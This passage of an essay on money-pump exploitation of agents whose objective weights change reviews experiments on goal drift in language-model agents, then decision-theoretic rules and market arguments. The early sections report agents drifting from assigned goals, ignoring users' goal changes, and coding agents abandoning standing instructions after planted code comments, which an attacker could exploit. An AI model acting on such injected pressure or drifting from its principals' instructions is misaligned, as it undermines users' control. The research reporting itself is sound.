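Every newer model kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters under investor pressure alone, apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then gave the models a history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted for 30 quarters, and had them manage the fund for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it fully.

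The models were harder to correct after a history that included a change of goal. When that history consisted of a 32-quarter first phase and ten more quarters of drift by GPT-4o-mini, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within the next ten quarters. The others mostly put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. Since the same models had resisted the pressure without this history, imitation of the earlier behavior seems a better explanation than a new tradeoff. This inertia could protect an agent from a money pump, because an agent that won't sell what it holds won't make the return trade.

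Another of their tests comes closer to an explicit change of weights. A model spent 15 quarters maximising profits, and then the researchers edited its system prompt to make the goal minimising emissions. In effect, the weight vector went from (1, 0) to (0, 1), while the model's earlier actions stayed in its context. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did the reasoning version of Claude in most runs. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude consistently kept pursuing profit. In nearly every run, the model pursued only one of the two goals after the change.

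The models that switched behave like the weight-conditioned agents in the earlier examples, at least for a single change from one extreme to the other. The other two behave as if their weights were fixed, which would protect them from a round trip but also means they ignore their user.

A user's message can also override the system prompt. When Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in the first user message, both GPT models followed the system prompt in all ten runs. The Gemini models and the standard version of Claude usually followed the user. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than those models did, though it was among the most prone to inherit drift. How closely a model follows its system prompt is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will inherit drift.

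The results also vary with the task. Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room in which the agent had to put insured patients first, despite pressure to prioritise the most seriously ill. Every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered after inheriting a drifted history under that pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio.

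### Coding agents that side with security

The best evidence for a changed tradeoff comes from programming. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 coding requests in random order, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. One instruction put efficiency before security by telling the agent to reuse a cached login check instead of running a new one for each sensitive operation. In the pressure condition, comments in the code contained arguments for the opposing value.

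Under pressure towards security, GPT-5 mini violated the efficiency instruction in no runs at the start and in every run by the ninth request. A second language model, which looked only for violations the agent had explicitly planned, found the same rise from 0 to 100%. Planned violations are hard to explain as forgetting the instruction. Imitation may have added to the rise once violations began, but it cannot account for the first ones.

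The drift was also stronger in one direction. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 readily abandoned an instruction to store passwords in the code when comments warned against it, but they rarely abandoned an instruction that favoured security. Merely losing track of instructions would not obviously explain this difference. Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed its instructions, but comments led it to stop anonymising user data, a drift away from privacy.

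Without any pressure, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 also violated the password instruction more often as the session went on. When the second model reviewed these sessions, it found no planned violations, and Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow the instruction. An automatic check of the code alone would not have distinguished these lapses from the deliberate violations.

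The pressure experiments don't rule out the possibility that the agents' own tastes stayed the same. The comments ranged from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that auditors had found a critical breach and that a ban took effect immediately. An agent that believed the notice might conclude that its employer's situation had changed or that it had received a newer order. It would then be learning about a fixed objective or following a new request. An experiment could test this by using only comments that contain no new facts or commands.

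Either way, someone who can edit the code can influence the agent. Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker could invent security concerns to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions. But a lopsided shift is less useful for a money pump, because a trader who can push GPT-5 mini towards security still needs some way to bring it back.

### Fading instructions and reminders

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, study models that take both a value and its intensity as input, and so closely resemble weight-conditioned agents. In one experiment, they told Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-32B to express either strong support for benevolence or strong opposition to it. They gave the instruction only at the first turn and then asked 100 questions, repeating the sequence 50 times for each setting. In both cases, the answers gradually moved back towards neutral, slightly faster when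 the models had been told to oppose benevolence.

The answers drift towards neutral from either side, which looks more like an instruction wearing off than a model acquiring a new tradeoff. The cause may not matter to someone trading with the model, who can predict how its choices will change and time offers accordingly if the instruction reliably wears off. Kim and colleagues measured one value at a time in written answers, so their experiment does not show how much of another objective the models would have given up for benevolence.

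Drift may also level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared three open models with GPT-4.1, which received the original goal and the same conversation. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible next token and grows as the probabilities differ. Over conversations of up to about ten turns, the gap fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing without limit. To estimate that level, they fitted

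$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

where $D_t$ is the divergence at turn *t*. When *b* is negative, the average change is zero at $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7.

The fit is weak evidence that something pulls the model back. Independent random noise around a constant level would also give a negative *b*, because a lower value tends to follow an unusually high one. A model can also differ from GPT-4.1 in style or vocabulary while making the same tradeoffs.

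For most of the models, the divergence fell immediately after a reminder, and in some cases it then began to rise again. If an agent's tradeoffs follow the same pattern, its choices will drift away from the user's goal, return after a reminder, and drift away again. A trader could then run a money pump by making one offer before each reminder and the opposite offer after it, so a user who sends reminders may unknowingly help the trader. Nobody has shown that choices between goods move in this way, but this pattern is a more plausible source of repeated reversals than steady drift in one direction.

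### Changed opinions and changed actions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a long discussion or reading. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated positions had shifted in 54.7% of cases. The figure was 72.7% when another model tried to persuade it. The shifts were smaller after reading. Grok 4's stated political positions shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read texts on the topic, and GPT-5's shifted in only 1.7% after it did its own research.

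Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. After debate, GPT-5's actions shifted in 40.6% of cases, less often than its stated positions did. Claude Sonnet 4's actions shifted more often than its stated positions, at 40.0% compared with 24.9%. Asking an agent about its priorities may therefore be a poor way to predict what it will buy.

Resolving a moral dilemma usually means favoring one principle over another, so a changed answer may well reflect a changed tradeoff. It may also reflect a good argument that the model's first answer had not taken into account. Geng and colleagues measured each position before and after adding context, but did not then try to restore the original position.

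A change in a question's format might be easier to reverse. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between the values models express in short answers and in long ones. If each format reliably brings out different values, a seller could switch a model back and forth by alternating between requests for one-word answers and essays. But the weak correlation could also come from noise, which a seller couldn't reliably exploit.

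### What a money pump would still need

A trader can exploit drift with a round trip only if the agent's tradeoff shifts and then shifts back, and the agent pays for a trade each time. The experiments provide good evidence of shifts, some of which are probably changes in the agents' tradeoffs. The evidence of reversals is only indirect. It comes mainly from the reminders, and the measure used does not isolate tradeoffs.

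The fund managers trade every quarter, but changing their minds costs them nothing in fees because, according to their prompt, the analysts have already accounted for trading fees. An agent that abandons profit for low emissions gives up growth, perhaps earning 2% a quarter instead of 9%, but gets a cleaner portfolio in return. Its outcome is therefore worse by the goal it was given, but not dominated.

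No published experiment seems to have offered a weight-conditioned language model a series of trades while its objective weights changed. The drift results are therefore not evidence that anyone has exploited such a model, or that the models would accept the prices needed to exploit them.

Economists have come closer to measuring exploitability, but they calculated it from a model's choices without making any trades. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) gave a GPT model budgets to divide between pairs of goods. Depending on the type of choice, between 81 and 95 of 100 sets of answers were fully consistent. The researchers also computed a money pump index, which *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) describes as a measure of what a trader could extract from cycles in a set of choices. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that these tests used only two goods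 and relatively few budgets. It also reports a later finding that assigning a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, makes its choices substantially less consistent.

Related work on beliefs has a result that resembles the rule for an agent learning about a fixed objective, whose expected future weight must equal its present one. If a system's current probabilities differ from the ones it should expect to hold after an update, a trader can offer bets that each look fair at the time but together guarantee a loss. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives the largest share of the system's starting wealth that the trader can be sure of taking:

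$$\frac{D}{1+D}$$

where *D* is the largest gap between the two sets of probabilities for any event. A gap of 0.25 would put a fifth of the system's wealth at risk. This covers changing beliefs, and there is no equivalent measurement for changing weights in a language model.

The simulated fund could be adapted to supply one. Suppose an agent starts with $100 million in fast-growing stocks, all prices stay constant, and every purchase or sale costs 1%. The researchers change its goal from profit to low emissions, then back to profit, and tell it at the start that only the final portfolio counts. An agent that sells everything and reinvests after each change pays the fee four times and ends with about $96.1 million in the same stocks. If the researchers also announced both changes in advance, they could see whether the agent looks ahead and refuses to trade.

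Raising the fee would help separate the explanations for drift. An agent that weighs profit against emissions should stop trading once the fee exceeds what the swap is worth to it, and the fee at which it stops would show its current tradeoff. An agent that is only copying its earlier purchases might keep buying at almost any price, and could lose more than the weighted-sum limit allows even though its weights never changed.

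## Decision rules that prevent exploitation without fixing the weights

An agent can keep adjustable weights and still avoid paying for trades that return it to where it started, if the current weights alone do not determine its choices. Suppose a designer lists every weight vector the user might set, and the agent ranks one option above another only if it scores higher under every vector on the list. The agent then uses its current weights only to choose among options that this rule leaves unranked.

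### Agreement across a set of weights

Call the set of listed vectors *W*. The agent ranks option *a* above option *b* if

$$w \cdot (a - b) > 0 \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in } W$$

where money counts as an objective with a constant weight of 1. Put the weights 0.8 and 0.2 from the X and Y example into *W*. Neither holding beats the other, because each weight favours a different one. X minus 1 is worse than X under both. But X minus 1 and Y are still unranked, since X minus 1 wins by 7 to 2 and loses by 1 to 8. Y beats X minus a fee only when the fee exceeds 6. Adding all the weights between 0.2 and 0.8 changes none of this, because each score moves in a straight line from one end to the other.

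These preferences are incomplete, and they stay the same throughout the episode even when the user's weights change. Incompleteness differs from indifference, which any small improvement breaks. An agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 is indifferent between X and Y, so adding one cent to either would settle the choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses the term "preferential gap" for cases where a small improvement may not settle the choice. It also mentions a model like the one here, in which the agent is undecided between several complete rankings and prefers one option to another only if it is higher in all of them.

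### Three rules on the same trades

In the version where only the final holding counts, the agent starts with X, the weight on the first objective goes from 0.8 to 0.2 and back, and the trader charges 1 for each swap.

The most cautious rule is to trade only when the new holding is better under every weight in *W*. The agent then refuses to swap X for Y minus 1, so it never pays a fee. Every trade it accepts raises its score under all the weights, so no sequence of trades can leave it worse off under any of them. But the agent also ignores the user's change. If the weight stays at 0.2, the agent still holds X, which scores 2, when Y minus 1 would have scored 7. The policies that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguously desirable have the same drawback.

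The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests a more permissive rule, which is never to choose an option that is worse under every weight in *W* than one already turned down. When the weight falls to 0.2, the agent follows the user and swaps X for Y minus 1, which the rule allows because Y minus 1 is not worse than X under every weight. When the weight rises again, the trader offers X back, which would leave the agent with X minus 2. The agent has already turned down X, and X minus 2 is worse than X under every weight, so it refuses and ends with Y minus 1.

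Thornley's rule blocks a return to X only if the agent would make a loss. If the trader offered X back and refunded the fee, the agent would end with X itself and could accept. It could also pay 1 to swap Y for a new option Z that scored 6 on both objectives, because Z minus 2 scores 4 under either weight, while X scores only 2 when the weight is 0.2.

A resolute agent plans using its initial weights. Under those weights, keeping X scores 8, going to Y and back scores 6, and ending with Y minus 1 scores 1. The agent therefore plans to refuse both offers and follows that plan.

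| Rule | Final holding if the weight returns to 0.8 | Score at 0.8 | Final holding if the weight stays at 0.2 | Score at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive choice | X minus 2 | 6 | Y minus 1 | 7 |
| Trade only on unanimous improvement | X | 8 | X | 2 |
| Refuse worse versions of rejected options | Y minus 1 | 1 | Y minus 1 | 7 |
| Resolute plan made at 0.8 | X | 8 | X | 2 |

Only the naive agent ends with a dominated outcome. But if the weight returns to 0.8, the user would prefer the naive agent, which scores 6, to one that follows Thornley's rule, which scores 1. The agent following the rule holds Y minus 1 and can't pay 1 more to get X back, though doing so would raise its score by 5. The rule helps when the trader keeps repeating the offers. At fees of 1, each round trip lowers the naive agent's final score by 2, so after four it would score 0.

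### A tradeoff that no rule escapes

A decision rule is fully responsive if it accepts every trade that raises the score of the agent's holding under the latest weights. When only the final holding counts, no fully responsive rule can always avoid dominated outcomes.

To prove this, take two holdings *x* and *y* and two weight vectors *w* and *w'* that the user might set. Let

$$d = w \cdot (x - y), \qquad d' = w' \cdot (x - y)$$

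so that *d* and *d'* are the amounts of money by which the agent values *x* above *y* under each vector. Suppose *d* is larger than *d'*, and pick two sums *p* and *q* such that

$$d' < p < q < d$$

The agent starts with *x*. While the weights are *w'*, the trader offers *y* plus *p* in exchange for *x*. The agent gives up *d'* and receives *p*, so its score rises and it must accept. When the weights are *w*, the trader offers *x* in exchange for *y* plus *q*. The agent gains *d* and pays *q*, so again it must accept. It ends with *x* minus (*q* − *p*), which is worse under every weight than the *x* it would have had if it had refused both offers, because money always counts.

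A negative *p* is a fee. For X and Y, *d* is 6 and *d'* is −6, and the two fees of 1 correspond to *p* = −1 and *q* = 1. As in the earlier fall from 0.8 to 0.6, the ranking does not have to reverse, so the proof covers any change in the rate at which the agent would exchange two holdings. A better memory or more foresight makes no difference, because full responsiveness already determines the agent's answer to each offer.

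An agent with fixed weights can also miss the best outcome. For example, it may accept X plus 1 when waiting would have brought an offer of X plus 2. But if it takes only trades that raise its score, it can never end with a lower score than if it had refused every offer, because every trade raises the same score.

To avoid the loss, an agent must therefore refuse at least one trade that the user's latest weights favour. An agent following Thornley's rule refuses the trade back from Y, while the resolute agent and a sophisticated agent that foresees that trade both refuse the initial swap from X to Y. The agent should keep X if the weight will change back, and otherwise take Y and stay there.

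### The dispute over incomplete preferences

Two small sets of offers test how well an agent with incomplete preferences avoids dominated outcomes. In the single-souring pump, the agent can keep X or move on to a choice between Y and X minus 1, which are unranked. If it moves on, it may pick X minus 1, although it could have kept X. In the single-sweetening pump, the agent can swap X for Y and then swap Y for X plus 1. An agent that trades only on unanimous improvement refuses the first swap, so it never reaches the offer of X plus 1.

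John Wentworth and David Lorell use the sweetening pump to argue that incomplete preferences are unstable. They picture the agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In this example, one member has a weight of 0.8 and vetoes the swap from X to Y, and the other has a weight of 0.2 and vetoes the swap from Y to X plus 1. Both members prefer X plus 1 to X, so they have a reason to make a deal.

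Suppose a coin toss decides whether the committee starts with X or Y, and the trader then offers both swaps in turn. With the vetoes in place, the committee ends with X half the time and Y half the time. Now suppose the 0.8 member drops its veto with probability one half and the 0.2 member, independently, with probability one third. The chance of holding Y rises to three quarters after the first offer and falls back to one half after the second. The committee ends with Y as often as before, but the other half of the time it is now equally likely to hold X or X plus 1, so both members are better off. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee will keep making such deals until none are left, and that its preferences will then be effectively complete. On this view, an agent with incomplete preferences either accepts dominated outcomes or ends up with effectively complete preferences.

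Thornley replies that this depends on a committee that judges each trade in isolation. An agent that knows about the later offer can swap X for Y without ranking Y above X, because the swap makes X plus 1 available. It may then keep Y or take X plus 1, and neither is worse than X. If the agent doesn't know about the later offer, it will miss X plus 1, but it won't notice and so has no reason to change itself.

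He grants that a designer who foresaw the offers might complete a myopic agent's preferences in advance. Even then, completing them need not help. Suppose it is equally likely that choosing Y leads to an offer of X plus 1 and that choosing X leads to an offer of Y plus 1. An agent that chooses X with probability *p* misses an improvement with probability

$$0.5p + 0.5(1 - p) = 0.5$$

whatever *p* is, so committing it to X or to Y gains nothing.

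Wentworth answers that real agents rarely know which offers are coming, and that this is easy to miss in small examples. Thornley would have the agent treat an uncertain offer as a gamble. If X plus 1 will become available with probability one half, and the agent would take it, then swapping X for Y is an even gamble between X plus 1 and Y. The gamble has an expected score of 5.5 under either weighting, while X scores 8 under one and 2 under the other. Neither option scores higher under both weightings, so they are unranked and the agent may keep X.

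The agent then turns down a swap that leads either to X plus 1, which is better than X, or to Y, which is not worse. One objection is that this passes up free money, but a general rule that favours such gambles produces a cycle. Suppose gamble A pays Y minus 1 on heads and X plus 1 on tails, and gamble B pays X minus 1 on heads and Y plus 1 on tails. By that rule, Y beats A, A beats X, X beats B, and B beats Y. An agent that followed the rule could be exploited by the same money pumps as the professor with his three contracts.

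Thornley's argument seems stronger for agents that look ahead and remember what they have turned down. Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies to agents that judge each trade on its own, as many systems probably do.

### Acting as if the preferences were complete

Thornley also shows that his rule never makes an agent choose an option that all its weights rank below another available one, if the agent knows the offers in advance and looks ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must choose between B and C. The rule could force it to take the worse option only by forbidding B, as worse than A, and leaving C, which is worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have seen that both options were worse than A and kept A.

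The guarantee fails for an agent that cannot foresee its options. If it swaps X for Y and the supplier of Y then closes, every remaining option may be worse than X, and the rule would forbid them all. A practical version of the rule would need an exception for such cases.

Within one episode, an agent that follows the rule can make the same choices as an agent with a fixed weight. The agent that ended with Y minus 1 chose as if its weight on the first objective had always been 0.3, since at that weight Y minus 1 scores 6, X scores 3 and X minus 2 scores 1. In another episode, the same agent might start with a weight of 0.8 and choose X over Y, which an agent fixed at 0.3 would not do. The user can still set the tradeoff, but has less influence as the episode goes on, because the agent won't accept a worse version of any option it has already turned down.

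*Money-Pump Arguments* contains a pump designed for agents that have incomplete preferences and do not look back in this way. The agent is offered X minus 1, then X minus 2, then Y, and the sequence ends if it accepts any of them. If it declines all three, it chooses between X and Y minus 1.

Gustafsson assumes that the agent is cautious, meaning that it avoids any move that could leave it worse off and could not leave it better off. At the last choice, X and Y minus 1 are unranked, so the agent can't rule out ending with Y minus 1. It would therefore take Y one step earlier. The step before that is then a choice between X minus 2 and Y, which are also unranked, so the agent can't rule out ending with X minus 2. It therefore takes X minus 1 at the start, although it could have had X by declining every other option.

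An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids exploitation. After turning down Y, it would not accept Y minus 1, and after turning down X minus 1, it would not accept X minus 2, so it can decline the opening offer without risk. Gustafsson objects to such rules because a rejected option is no longer available. At the last choice, the only thing wrong with Y minus 1 is that the agent could once have had Y, and he holds that a rational choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley responds that what matters for artificial agents is what they will do, whatever rationality requires of them, and that nothing stops an agent from consulting a record of what it has refused.

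### Pumps that defeat foresight

Foresight cannot replace such a rule, because some money pumps exploit even agents that foresee every offer. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes one with a persistent trader. Suppose the dean makes the professor three offers whatever he does, and repeats any offer that he refuses. One trade would leave the professor with C less $20, two with B less $40 and three with A less $60. He prefers each of these to the one before, and he prefers C less $20 to A, which he starts with. At the last offer, he will trade whatever he holds. Knowing this, he also accepts the first two offers, because a refusal wouldn't end the sequence and would leave him one trade short, with an outcome he likes less. He finishes with A less $60.

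A weakness of this reasoning is that the professor must trust his later judgment even after a refusal that the same reasoning counts as irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with the version in which the dean asks for a payment at the outset. In that version, every choice that foresight recommends ends the sequence, so the professor needs to trust himself only at points he could reach by choosing rationally. If differences of one cent never reverse his preferences, he loses a million dollars in a longer version of the scheme.

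The professor's preferences are stable, but Rabinowicz also discusses an agent that expects its beliefs to change in a way it does not now trust. It thinks there is a one in five chance that tomorrow it will consider some event at most 50% likely. It now thinks that if this shift happens, the event will really be 75% likely. A bookmaker sells the agent two bets. The first costs 1 and pays 5 if the shift happens. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if the event occurs, with a refund if there is no shift. If the shift happens, the bookmaker buys the second bet back for 10.

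The agent considers each price fair when it accepts, but it loses 1 whether or not the shift happens. Without the shift, it loses the 1 it paid for the smaller bet, and with it, the agent gains 4 on that bet but loses 5 on the other. Refusing today's bets doesn't help if the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer anyway and adds a small bonus to every bet, because accepting today then looks better whatever happens tomorrow. The trader who sold protection against an irrevocable swap also relied on a later offer that the agent couldn't stop.

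### Deciding on all the offers together

Rabinowicz argues that all these victims also decide on each offer separately, and he calls such agents disunified. A unified agent chooses once among all the possible combinations of answers, and that choice settles what it does later. For X and Y, it would choose between ending with X, Y minus 1 or X minus 2, and no competent agent that likes money picks X minus 2 when X is available. He therefore reads money-pump arguments as conditional advice that an agent should have consistent preferences if it wants to decide issue by issue, because inconsistent ones may cost it money.

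Deciding on everything together has its own problems. Twenty offers that the agent can accept or refuse give over a million combinations, and the agent must be able to stick to the one it chooses. When the weights change, someone must also decide which weights to use to rank the combinations. Unity rules out X minus 2, but it does not determine whether the agent should end with X or with Y minus 1.

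The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that falling for a money pump spread over time shows any irrationality. As Rabinowicz reports his view, an agent facing the first offer can only predict its later choices, not make them. Refusing every offer is therefore not one of its options, so it has not passed up a better option. Its losses are a tax on its preferences, and rationality does not require it to want to avoid that tax.

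Rabinowicz replies with a modified example, in which the agent could settle the whole sequence at the start but habitually decides offer by offer. "Refuse everything" is then available, and the agent still loses money. Levi answered that such an agent is irrational because it ignores some of its options, whatever its preferences. Rabinowicz thinks this standard is too demanding, since every choice could be described in more detail than anyone considers. He would require only that an agent that considers a dominated option also consider one that dominates it. An agent that decides offer by offer meets this requirement because it considers neither "accept everything" nor "refuse everything".

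Levi's original point seems right for an agent that cannot control its later weights, as the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma suggested. But the designer of an artificial agent can decide whether "refuse everything" is an option. The agent has that option if its software can store a plan and enforce it, but not if each reply depends only on the latest weights.

### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

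An agent that follows a stored plan is using resolute choice, and *Money-Pump Arguments* argues that no version of resolute choice answers a money pump. If the plan overrides the agent's preferences, the agent acts against them. When the weight is 0.2, for example, Y minus 1 scores 7 and X scores 2, but the agent keeps X because it made the plan when X scored 8, under weights that no longer apply.

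The agent might instead change its preferences to fit the plan. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the money-pump argument, because the agent escapes by giving up the preferences that the argument criticizes. A weight-conditioned agent that did this would return to a weight of 0.8 and ignore its input. Or the agent might value keeping its plans, or not being pumped, as an end in itself. Gustafsson regards this as letting a sunk cost affect the choice, since the agent has already paid the fee when it gets the offer to return.

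Another possibility is that adopting a plan removes the ability to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because people can still break plans they have made. He adds that a binding plan would be an option the original problem did not include, and that it may have a price.

The point about ability matters little for software, which can enforce a plan that a person could break. The point about price still applies. When the trader threatened the irrevocable swap, the agent paid 3 for what was in effect a binding plan and ended with X minus 3. If it can bind itself for free, it keeps X, which is better than X minus 3 under both weights. Edward McClennen, the main defender of resolute choice, justified it on similar grounds. According to Rabinowicz, McClennen held that an agent should stick to a plan when it is a reasonable compromise that benefits all the agent's earlier and later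 selves. The plan to keep X meets that test when the alternative is paying for protection, but not when the alternative is Y minus 1, which the later self prefers.

Gustafsson's objection is weaker for an agent with incomplete preferences. Its plan only has to choose between options the agent doesn't rank, so following the plan never means choosing an option that is worse under all its weights. The remaining part of his objection is that a past plan is no reason to choose one unranked option over another.

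### Limits on the input itself

A designer can also leave the decision rule alone and restrict changes to the weights, most obviously by limiting who can make them. If the agent accepts new weights only from its user, through a channel that web pages and sellers cannot write to, a trader can no longer cause the round trips by changing the weights itself. The trader can still exploit the user's own changes, and drift in the agent's behaviour may bypass the channel.

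Limiting how often the weights may change caps the agent's loss. In the X and Y example, an agent that starts with X at a weight of 0.8 pays at most one fee per change, and each fee is below 6, so it loses less than 18 over three changes. If the agent earns its score every period, a minimum time between changes can also let it earn back the fees. Holding Y for two periods while the weight is 0.2 adds 12 to the total, which covers a fee of up to 6 in each direction. But a user with an urgent reason to change the weights has to wait.

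Another option is for the agent to trade only if the gain exceeds the price by some margin, say 0.5. If the weight drifts between 0.80 and 0.75, and the premium for X between 6 and 5, the agent demands at least 5.5 to give up X and pays at most 5.5 to get it back, so the trader can't profit. The agent still acts on a deliberate change from 0.8 to 0.2, because the gain of 6 exceeds the fee of 1 plus the margin. Pitis's historical discounting damps small changes in a similar way, by blending new weights with old ones.

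None of these limits avoids the tradeoff. The margin makes the agent refuse some trades that the user's weights slightly favour, and it reduces the cost of a large round trip only from just under 12 to just under 11. A spending cap limits the total cost over the whole episode. With a cap of 2, the agent could follow the user from X to Y and back once, and would then stop paying. It would end with X minus 2, which is a dominated outcome but scores 6 by the user's final weights, compared with 1 for the agent that refuses to return.

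The agent could also tell the user what a trade will cost before making it. When the user asks for thoroughness again in the evening, the assistant can report that it has already paid one fee today and that switching back will cost another. If the user still wants to switch, they will pay the second fee knowingly.

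## Whether competition favours agents with fixed weights

A common argument is that competition will eliminate agents whose weights change. Exploitable agents lose money, so their owners replace them or repair them, most obviously by giving them a single fixed weighting. Nau and McCardle (1991) use the phrase "Bayesians are made, not born" to sum up what they call conventional wisdom, that traders who exploit inconsistent agents create selective pressure towards consistent ones.

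*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) separates two versions of the argument. In one, money pumps bankrupt people with unusual preferences, who then have little effect on the economy. In the other, people rarely trade themselves into poverty, so the preferences that would lead them to do it must be rare. Both versions assume that someone will exploit exploitable preferences, which often doesn't happen in a competitive market.

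### What rival traders do to a money pump

Laibson's example is an agent called Naif, who has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Naif's score is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the three amounts. Today the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the last two days count equally. Tomorrow the weights on those two days will be 1 and 0.5, but Naif expects them to stay equal.

A single trader offers Naif 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units over three days for its original bundle. Naif scores the two equally and accepts. The next day Naif's weights have changed, and it accepts a trader's offer to replace the remaining two days' amounts with 1.84 and 0.92 units. Naif ends up with less on every day than it had at the start, and the traders have gained about 0.33 units.

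| | Single trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The first trade gives Naif 5.83 units for 6. If a unit costs the same on any day, a rival could offer 5.9 units and still make a profit. Rivals could keep outbidding each other until Naif gets the full 6. Naif's preferences still change when traders compete, but the second trade just reverses the first.

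*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, which extends this protection to any consumer with time-separable preferences, meaning that total utility is a sum of separate values for each period. The theorem holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour.

The reasoning is roughly that when everyone trades at the same known prices, each trade exchanges bundles of equal market value. A consumer who finished with less of everything would hold a bundle worth less at those prices, so they must have thrown something away. With time-separable preferences, they would do better to consume the surplus today, because that doesn't affect what they will want later. The agent in an earlier example discarded half its wealth only because its consumption in the first period would have changed its later tastes.

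The theorem also assumes that consumers predict prices correctly, and it describes an equilibrium that may not exist. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that when preferences are dynamically inconsistent, there may be no correctly predicted prices at which supply equals demand and everyone chooses what is best for them.

Transaction costs weaken the protection. Suppose that each of Naif's trades in the competitive market costs 0.01 units. Naif still finds each trade worth making at the time, so it ends with its original bundle less 0.02 units. This outcome is dominated, even though no trader has profited. A sophisticated agent, which foresees that it will reverse the first trade, would make neither. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, find that with transaction costs such losses are plausible only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour.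 Competition would then penalise agents that predict their own behaviour badly, but an agent that correctly forecast its changing weights could survive. The usual weight-conditioned agents are still at risk, because they plan as if their current weights will last.

In Laibson's example, a sophisticated agent keeps its 3, 2 and 1 units even when it faces a single trader, because its starting bundle already suits its later weights and it has no unwanted later trade to fear. The agent with X and Y did face such a trade, so a trader could charge it for protection.

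### Changing weights that look fixed

Selden and Wei give another condition that rules out money pumps in a competitive market, and it does not require time-separable preferences. The agent's first-period and second-period utilities must take the forms

$$U^{(1)} = f_1\big(g(c_1)c_2,\; g(c_1)c_3\big), \qquad U^{(2)} = f_2\big(g(c_1)c_2,\; g(c_1)c_3\big)$$

where $c_t$ is consumption in period *t*. The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ can differ, so tastes can change, but first-period consumption affects the later amounts only by scaling them, through the same function *g*. How much the agent spends in the first period then doesn't depend on its later tastes or on later prices. This is one of the cases mentioned earlier in which naive and sophisticated agents choose the same plan as someone with constant tastes.

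Naif fits this condition. Putting its weights into Selden and Wei's formula for logarithmic preferences gives

$$\hat U = \ln c_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln c_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln c_3$$

The second and third days have weights of 2/3 and 1/3. These add up to the same total as on the first day, which is 1, and have the same two-to-one ratio as on the second day. With 6 units to spend and equal prices, an agent that kept these weights throughout would choose 3 units for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. Naif ends up with the same amounts in the competitive market.

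Such a market seems unable to select for fixed weights, since it gives both agents the same final consumption. Outside the market, a single trader can pump Naif but not the agent with fixed weights, and Selden and Wei say that their condition does not protect against carefully chosen trades there. An agent could therefore do well for years among competing sellers and still be easy to exploit in a private negotiation.

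Competition can also leave an agent worse off without any money pump. In Laibson's example, a sophisticated agent with Naif's true preferences starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units and ends with 3, 2 and 1 in the competitive market. The total is still 6, so the agent has lost nothing to a trader, but the new bundle is worse by the weights it holds on each of the three days.

The agent makes the trade because it knows that if it left 3.5 units for the last two days, its second-day self would divide them into 2.33 and 1.17. Given that split, it does better by its first-day weights to take an extra half unit on the first day. It would do better still by those weights if nobody could trade on the second day. The agent could in principle buy a contract that bound its later self, but Laibson points out that a third party might undo the contract, and that irrevocable contracts are risky for anyone who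 may have made a mistake.

### Long contracts with naive consumers

*Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) studies firms that know how a consumer's tastes will change and design contracts around this. In the paper's example, a consumer has an income of 1 to spread over three periods. Spending *c* in a period gives satisfaction of $\sqrt{c}$, and the consumer always counts the present in full and everything later at half. The consumer also wrongly believes that they will be patient from the next period on.

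If the consumer had to choose a fixed plan, they would take 2/3 of their income now and 1/6 in each of the two later periods. A firm instead offers them 8/27 now and a choice in the second period. They can wait and receive 50/27 in the third period, or take 8/27 at once and 7/81 in the third. The consumer expects to wait, so the contract looks as good to them as the fixed plan. When the second period comes, they take the money at once. The firm could promise 50/27, almost twice the consumer's income, because it knew they would not wait. It pays out 55/81 in total and keeps about 32% of the consumer's income.

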